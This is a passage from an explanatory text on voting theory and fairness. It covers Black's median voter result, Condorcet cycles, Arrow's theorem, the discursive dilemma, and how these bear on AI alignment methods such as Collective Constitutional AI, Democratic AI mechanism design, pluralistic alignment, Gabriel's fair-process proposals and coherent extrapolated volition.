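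### When voting finds a winner

The second vote used only first choices, but each citizen also has a view about the schemes he rejects. Assume the entitlement theorist thinks a tax is worse the more it takes from Ana. The other three rankings follow from the citizens' own rules.

| Citizen | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entitlement theorist | No tax | Moderate tax | High tax | Equal incomes |
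| Wants a floor of 50 | Moderate tax | High tax | Equal incomes | No tax |
| Follower of Rawls | High tax | Equal incomes | Moderate tax | No tax |
| Wants equal incomes | Equal incomes | High tax | Moderate tax | No tax |

If we order the schemes from least to most redistribution, each citizen has one favorite and likes the others less the further they lie from it on either side. Such rankings are called single-peaked. In the 1940s, the Scottish economist Duncan Black showed that if every ranking is single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, one option beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. That option is the favorite of the median voter, the one in the middle when we order voters by their favorites.

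With four citizens, the moderate and high taxes tie. If a second entitlement theorist joins them, the favorites in order are no tax, no tax, moderate tax, high tax and equal incomes. The moderate tax, in the middle, beats each of the others by three votes to two. If the fifth voter wants equal incomes instead, the high tax wins. Either way the official gets a clear answer, but it depends on who votes and doesn't show which theory is better.

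Median voting has an advantage over averaging because it rewards exaggeration less. When Xannon averaged the three proposals for dividing the pie, Zaire could get more by demanding all of it. The median of the three proposals gives Zaire a third, even if Zaire demands the whole pie. But a voter with good reasons for an extreme view has no more influence than one who is exaggerating.

### A cycle over work tests

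Tax policies also differ in ways that don't fit on one line. Suppose some poor people in the country work long hours and others could work but don't, and the official considers three policies:

- **X:** no transfer.
- **Y:** an unconditional transfer to everyone who is poor.
- **Z:** a transfer only to poor people who pass a work test.

An entitlement theorist ranks the three options X, Z, Y, because Z takes less from taxpayers than Y does. A believer in effort desert ranks them Z, Y, X. He wants to reward only people who work, but would rather pay some who don't than give hard workers nothing. An egalitarian who cares about equal standing ranks them Y, X, Z. She finds it so demeaning to make people prove their worth to an official that she prefers no transfer to Z.

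Y beats X by two votes to one, since only the entitlement theorist prefers X. Z beats Y, since only the egalitarian prefers Y. But X beats Z, since the entitlement theorist and the egalitarian both prefer X. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. The French philosopher Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

When three options lie on a line and every voter's ranking is single-peaked, no voter ranks the middle option last. Here each policy is some voter's last choice, so no arrangement of the policies on a line makes all three rankings single-peaked.

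An official who wants a result could hold two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining policy in the second.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | Y | Y against Z | Z |
| Y against Z | Z | Z against X | X |
| X against Z | X | X against Y | Y |

The policy that enters last always wins, so the official could get whichever policy he wanted by setting the order, even if he followed the majority in every vote.

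Cycles needn't be common. If three voters ranked three options at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, about 6 percent, would produce one. Real rankings aren't random, and people who agree about what matters will rarely produce a cycle. Cycles are more likely when a policy has several features, such as its size and its conditions, and people with different theories of fairness care about different features.

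### Arrow's theorem

It is natural to look for a better voting rule. In 1951, the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that there is a limit to what any rule can do. Suppose a rule has to turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent collective ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
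- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single voter's preferences always prevail.

Majority voting meets all three conditions but doesn't always produce a consistent ranking. A points system does, but it violates the second condition. Suppose a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. X, Y and Z then get three points each. If the entitlement theorist changes his mind about Z and ranks the policies X, Y, Z, then Y has four points and X still has three. Y now ranks above X, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y.

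Groups can make reasonable decisions despite Arrow's theorem. If everyone's rankings are single-peaked, majority voting is enough. Sen also showed that the theorem depends on the rule using only rankings. If the official could compare how well off Ana and Ben would be, he could choose the scheme with the most total welfare, or the one that is best for whoever is worse off. Both methods avoid the theorem's result, but the first is Harsanyi's answer and the second is Rawls's, so the official would have to settle part of the original dispute before he could count the votes.

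### Voting on reasons or on results

Groups often have to agree on reasons as well as a decision. Suppose three judges have to decide whether the law requires a tax on Ana's income. They agree that it does only if two premises are true: redistribution should reduce income gaps caused by luck, and luck caused the gap between Ana's income and other people's.

| | Should luck-based gaps be redistributed? | Is this gap due to luck? | Tax Ana? |
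|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The first two judges are meritocrats, but the second thinks Ana earned her income through hard work. The third accepts entitlement theory and thinks Ana may keep what she got by luck. Each judge is consistent, but by majority vote the court accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

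If the court votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from them, it taxes Ana, although two of the three judges think it shouldn't. But it can give reasons for its decision and apply them in the next case. If it votes on the conclusion, most of the judges get the result they want, but the court can't explain it, because the two judges who oppose the tax reject different premises and a majority accepts each premise.

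In 2002, List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure that treats all people alike and all questions alike can always turn individuals' consistent judgments on such connected questions into a complete and consistent collective judgment. A court that votes only on the premises avoids the problem because it treats the premises differently from the conclusion.

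AI developers face the same choice. They can ask the public to vote on principles for an AI constitution, which are premises, or they can ask people to rate answers and fit a reward to the ratings, which works like a hidden vote on conclusions. In a vote, the three judges would approve both principles, but most of them would prefer answers that leave Ana's income alone. So developers who consulted the same people could train models that give opposite advice, depending on which method they used.

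### A constitution from the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that works on public participation in technology, let members of the public write and vote on principles for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how they turned the votes into a constitution:

1. They recruited 1,002 American adults who had already heard of generative AI.
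2. Participants voted on statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. The researchers supplied 21 examples to start with. After they had removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant proposals, 275 statements remained.
3. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted.
4. Each statement got a score, which the researchers call group-aware consensus. With two groups, it is the share of the first group that agrees multiplied by the share of the second group that agrees.
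5. The researchers took the statements with the highest scores until they had 95 different ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cutoff at a score of 0.723.
6. They merged similar statements and rewrote them as 75 instructions for comparing answers.

The process was stricter than a majority vote, though Caputo describes it as a kind of majority rule. Since neither share can be more than 1, a statement needed the agreement of at least 72.3 percent of each group, so either group could block what the other wanted. This was meant to protect the smaller group from the larger one.

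The scoring also rewards vague wording when people disagree. These figures are invented:

| Statement | First group agrees | Second group agrees | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should be fair | 95% | 95% | 0.90 |
| The AI should favor taxing high earners to help low earners | 80% | 35% | 0.28 |
| The AI should favor letting people keep what they earn | 40% | 85% | 0.34 |

Only the first statement would get into the constitution, because both groups can read their own theory into it. He and his colleagues note that ambiguous wording helps legislatures agree on laws for the same reason.

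In the actual vote, one of the researchers' example statements was that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another was that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Both failed because the groups did not reach consensus on them. The final constitution includes principles for encouraging the common good and respecting human autonomy, but does not rank them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

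They also had two statements about fairness, one that the AI should be fair and one that it must be fair and impartial. The researchers decided that the second covered the first, and wrote "Choose the response that is most fair and impartial." Someone who agreed that the AI should be fair because she wanted smaller income gaps might not have been thinking mainly of impartiality. And since all four citizens are impartial, adding "impartial" doesn't help a judge choose between the schemes.

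Consensus can produce specific principles on questions that people agree about. The public constitution says the model should not show people how to harm themselves and should be accessible to people with disabilities. These principles are fairly specific, and they passed because hardly anyone opposed them. But the constitution also has a principle that the model should prefer the "most acceptable" answer, which He and colleagues say gives no clear guidance. On questions like Ana's tax, the method tends to produce general principles.

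The number of groups also affects how much support a statement needs. If the software had found four groups instead of two, the score would have been the product of four shares, and a statement with equal support in every group would have needed about 92 percent in each to reach the cutoff. A constitution of this kind can therefore contain less when a society has more divisions, unless the researchers lower the cutoff.

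Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public constitution relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability, and did about as well as the other in mathematics and language. The two models were similar in how well they represented the opinions of different political groups relative to each other. These are good results for public participation, but the researchers had no direct way to measure how well either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) observed that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow specific principles. None of the tests shows what either model would do with Ana's income.

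### A rule trained to win votes

We could let people live under different rules and vote for the one they prefer, instead of asking them about principles. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues tried this with a four-player investment game in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). In each of ten rounds, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins depending on the group. Players could keep their coins or put them into a shared fund, which grew by 60 percent. A rule then divided the fund among the players.

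Suppose the richest player puts in 5 of 10 coins and the other three put in both of their 2 coins. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6, and the three rules that the researchers wrote themselves divide it like this:

| Rule | Richest player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian: in proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

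The researchers, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, wanted an AI system to find a more popular rule. They first trained neural networks to imitate people who had played the game. Another network then tried out rules on these virtual players and learned which ones won the most votes. Finally, new groups of people played under the learned rule and one of the rival rules, and voted for the one they wanted to play under again.

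The learned rule won 66.2 percent of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8 percent against the libertarian rule and 54.5 percent against the liberal egalitarian rule. Like the liberal egalitarian rule, it paid players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but it gave almost nothing to those who contributed less than about half. When the starting amounts were most unequal, it won 47.4 percent against the liberal egalitarian rule, too close to 50 percent to show which rule players preferred.

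The researchers also trained 61 former players for about an hour to act as referees and paid them £2 for every vote they won, but 63.3 percent of voters preferred the learned rule. The referees were less willing than the network to withhold money from rich players who contributed little, and they rewarded poorer players too little for contributing most of what they had.

In another test, the researchers trained a rule on simulated players who cared only about their own returns. When the starting amounts were unequal, this rule paid mainly the three poorer players, who could outvote the rich one. But the rich player soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up with less. Voters preferred the original learned rule by 57.2 percent to 42.8 percent. Even a majority that cares only about its own income may have reason not to take all it can from the minority.

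The votes are weak evidence about fairness, though, because people may have chosen the rule that paid them best, as Ana and Ben might if they voted on their own tax. The best predictor of a player's vote was how much the player got back relative to their starting coins. The uninvolved spectators in the experiments on dividing bonuses had no such motive. The game also gave players their coins at random, so a follower of Nozick could accept almost any division the players had agreed to. The "libertarian" rule, which pays people what their contributions yield, is closer to market desert than to Nozick's view.

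Koster and colleagues found no cycles in simulated elections among 100 rules, but all their virtual players voted by comparing their own returns. The cycle over work tests arose because the voters cared about different things, so these simulations can't show that such cycles are rare.

The researchers admit that a system trained to win majorities could let the many exploit the few, and suggest adding protections for minorities. They see less danger in their game because the disadvantaged players outnumbered the advantaged one. An entitlement theorist would draw the opposite conclusion, since Ana is in the minority. The suggestion also doesn't specify what minorities need protection from, which could be poverty or taxes. The researchers present the method as a tool for designing policies, and say elected representatives should decide whether to adopt them.

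Later researchers have also used systems that learn a rule, but not always with a vote. *HCMD-zero* (2022) presented a more general method for finding rules that people prefer, and tested it on an investment game with real money. The system in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) instead tries to maximize the sum of everyone's returns. A planner with that goal would choose no tax for Ana and Ben, because that gives the highest total, 160. This approach doesn't need a vote, but it depends on the designers' earlier choice of what counts as a good result.

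### Leaving the disagreement in

In Koster's game, the chance that a group would play the last rounds under a rule was equal to that rule's share of the group's votes, so a rule with one vote out of four had a 25 percent chance. Players therefore had no reason to vote for anything but their real favorite. The minority also had a chance of getting its preferred rule, which it would not have had under a majority vote, much as a lottery gives each of two patients a chance of getting the kidney.

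AI models could do something similar. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) distinguishes three ways for a model to handle disagreement. It can cover the range of views people hold, follow whichever view the user specifies, or give each view as often as it occurs in some population. Suppose 50 percent of people favor the moderate tax, 30 percent the high tax and 20 percent no tax. A model that matched these shares would recommend no tax one time in five. That might suit a researcher who wants to predict a survey, but an official who asked once would get one of the three recommendations at random.

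A model that matches the views of a whole population can also hide serious mistakes about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size. In the first, 80 percent of people prefer one option, and in the second, 20 percent do. A model that reversed the two figures would still match the overall 50–50 split.

Developers may lose useful information when they reduce disagreement to a majority verdict. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated chatbot answers, and people who rated the same answer disagreed about 85 percent of the time. Training models on all the ratings reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than training them on the majority's verdicts. The study was about offensive answers, mostly to questions related to gender,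 so its findings may not apply to taxes.

Wu and Bodhwani accept that combining judgments can still be useful when a system has to choose an action, as the official must when he sets Ana's tax.

### A fair way to choose principles?

In 2020, Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argued that AI developers should look for a fair way to choose principles rather than try to identify the true moral theory and build it into their systems. Even if they found the true theory, they couldn't convince everyone else, so they would be imposing their values on people who reasonably disagreed. Huang and colleagues offer their public constitution as one attempt at a fair process, because every participant had an equal opportunity to vote. Gabriel described three possible ways to choose principles fairly.

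The first is an overlapping consensus, Rawls's term for agreement on principles that people support for different reasons. Gabriel's main example is human rights, which one person may defend because life is sacred and another because they prevent suffering. But he notes that the most widely supported rights are mostly rights against mistreatment, which leave many questions open. Rights to goods such as health care would give an AI system more guidance, but fewer people accept them. For example, an entitlement theorist will agree that nobody may torture Ben but won't accept that Ana must pay for his doctor.

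People can also mistake agreement on words for consensus. In 2019, Anna Jobin and two colleagues examined 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI and found that they converged on five principles, one of which was justice and fairness, but differed substantially over what the principles meant and how to apply them. The guidelines often gave different principles the same name, whereas in an overlapping consensus people accept the same principle, though perhaps for different reasons.

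This route assumes less about fairness than the other two. It starts from the idea that people are free and equal, which all four citizens could accept in some sense. But it may not reach any conclusion about Ana's income. If the official can act only on principles that everyone supports, each citizen has a veto, and the result depends on what happens when they disagree.

For his second route, Gabriel adapts the veil of ignorance and asks which principles for AI people would choose if they didn't know their own position or moral beliefs. He thinks they would want AI to be safe and under some human control. More tentatively, he suggests they would oppose large gaps between the people who benefit from AI and those who lose, and might even require AI to benefit the worst-off most. He and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose rules for AI without knowing how the rules would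 affect them. Not knowing made participants more concerned about fairness and more supportive of protecting the worst-off.

A follower of Rawls will see that as evidence that the veil removes bias. Nozick had objected that it removes the wrong information. In his view, people who don't know who made or bought anything can't choose to let the owners keep it, so they will judge distributions by their results, which rules out entitlement theory from the start. Rawls can reply that people behind the veil could still choose a general rule that lets owners keep what they acquire. But they would choose it only if they expected to do well under it, and Nozick didn't think people's rights depended on that. The veil therefore assumes a disputed conception of fairness.

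The third route is to combine people's views by voting or some other democratic process. Gabriel recognizes that voting paradoxes could return, and that somebody has to decide who may vote and whether votes go to individuals or countries. The advantage over the veil is that people have actually endorsed the result, so citizens who lose may accept a decision as legitimate even though they still think it unfair.

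But a vote on Ana's income assumes that the group has the right to decide it. Nozick challenged this assumption with a story about a slave. The slave's master first becomes kinder, then hands over control to 10,000 people, who decide by majority vote what the slave must do. Eventually they let the slave vote too, although the slave's vote will matter only if the others tie. Nozick asked at what point the person had stopped being a slave. Defenders of democracy can answer that a taxed citizen can choose her work, leave the country and campaign for different laws. They can add that when a state protects Ana's 120, it enforces a rule that Ben may never have accepted. These are good replies, but they are arguments about property, and a democratic procedure can't settle them neutrally if one side denies that the procedure applies.

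In later work, Gabriel takes a more definite position, arguing that egalitarian norms of justice apply to AI in some settings and that developers in those settings must pay particular attention to the worst-off. He and the philosopher Geoff Keeling have also developed the idea of fair procedure into a theory of alignment as the fair treatment of claims. According to *A Matter of Principle* (2025), a University of Oxford announcement of a talk by Gabriel, the right principles for AI are those that suitable processes produce.

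Such a theory must explain what it means to treat claims fairly. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of another talk, proposes Broome's answer that we should respect claims in proportion to their strength. But Broome didn't settle what gives people claims, so people using the procedure would still have the same dispute over Ana's income.

MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) reports that Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examined three current methods, namely crowdsourcing, training on human ratings and constitutional AI. They argue that when people reasonably disagree about morality, none of these methods gives us enough reason to think a model's controversial answers are correct, or makes those answers politically legitimate. A national referendum might do better on legitimacy, since citizens already accept its authority over many matters,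 but it would be no better at showing which answer is correct.

### What people would want if they knew more

A different approach is to aggregate the views people would hold after correcting their mistakes. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed this as a goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, came closer to their own ideals, and had spent longer growing up together. It would do this for humanity as a whole and look for the wishes that converge. Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, presents this as an alternative to programming any particular moral theory into a machine.

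Nobody knows how to carry out such a prediction. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes Yudkowsky as calling it "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless" with ordinary programming, and adds that he considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it. The proposal is still useful as a thought experiment because it separates disagreements that better information would resolve from those that would remain.

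More knowledge would probably settle part of the public dispute about taxes. Many Americans share a meritocratic standard but disagree about whether the rich were lucky, so their views might converge if they knew. The four citizens, however, already know everything relevant about Ana and Ben. Faster thinking could expose contradictions in their theories, but each might end up with a more consistent version of the view he started with.

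The condition about growing up together might produce more agreement among the citizens, but it is the hardest to interpret neutrally. They might all have come to believe in market desert if they had grown up in a town of small traders, or to prefer equal incomes if they had grown up in a commune. The AI would have to decide which upbringing counted as an improvement, and the two would teach different views of fairness.

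Yudkowsky later explained that the AI should act only on the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that agree, so "coherent" doesn't mean that all of them must. Where the wishes diverge, the AI should keep acceptable options open and not decide for people. This caution makes it less likely that the AI would impose one theory on everybody, but it can't be neutral about Ana's tax for long. If humanity's wishes never converge on redistribution and the AI therefore leaves incomes alone, Ana keeps 120, or 70 if the AI starts in a country that already has the high tax.

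Extrapolation also assumes that everyone's wishes count, and probably that they count equally. Most people will accept that as a starting point. A follower of Nozick could accept it for many decisions and still deny that Ana's rights depend on what humanity would want, however wise humanity became. So the proposal presupposes an answer to who has a say in the four schemes, even though it doesn't presuppose any of the schemes themselves.

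In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that societies hold together because they have ways of resolving conflicts, even though their members want different things. They reject the assumption that disagreements are ultimately misunderstandings about a goal that everyone's better self would endorse. A country can have elections, courts and a tax system without agreeing on a theory of justice. This account describes most countries better than the idea of a hidden consensus does, but a stable arrangement can still be unfair. Leibo and colleagues accept that the norms that help people cooperate can also keep bad behavior in place.

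A collective decision may also outlast the views that produced it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use a mathematical model to study what happens when AI assistants learn people's values and then influence those values in turn. At each step, the assistant updates its picture of the user:

new picture = (1 − *λ*) × old picture + *λ* × user's current values

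Here *λ* is how quickly the assistant learns. If a user's support for redistribution rises from 0 to 1 on some scale and stays there, an assistant with a *λ* of 0.1 will estimate it at only about 0.65 after ten steps. In the full model, the assistant also pulls the user back toward this outdated estimate, which slows the change in the user's views. If the pull is strong and the assistant learns slowly, people can get stuck with values that no longer suit their circumstances, which Tomašev and colleagues call value lock-in.

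The model was built to explore possibilities, so it can't be used to estimate how likely lock-in is. But the same problem would affect any method that collects people's views once and then trains an AI model on them. Voters who change their minds about the moderate tax can replace it at the next election, but they may be slower to change their minds if they have been getting advice from an AI model that learned its idea of fairness from the last election.
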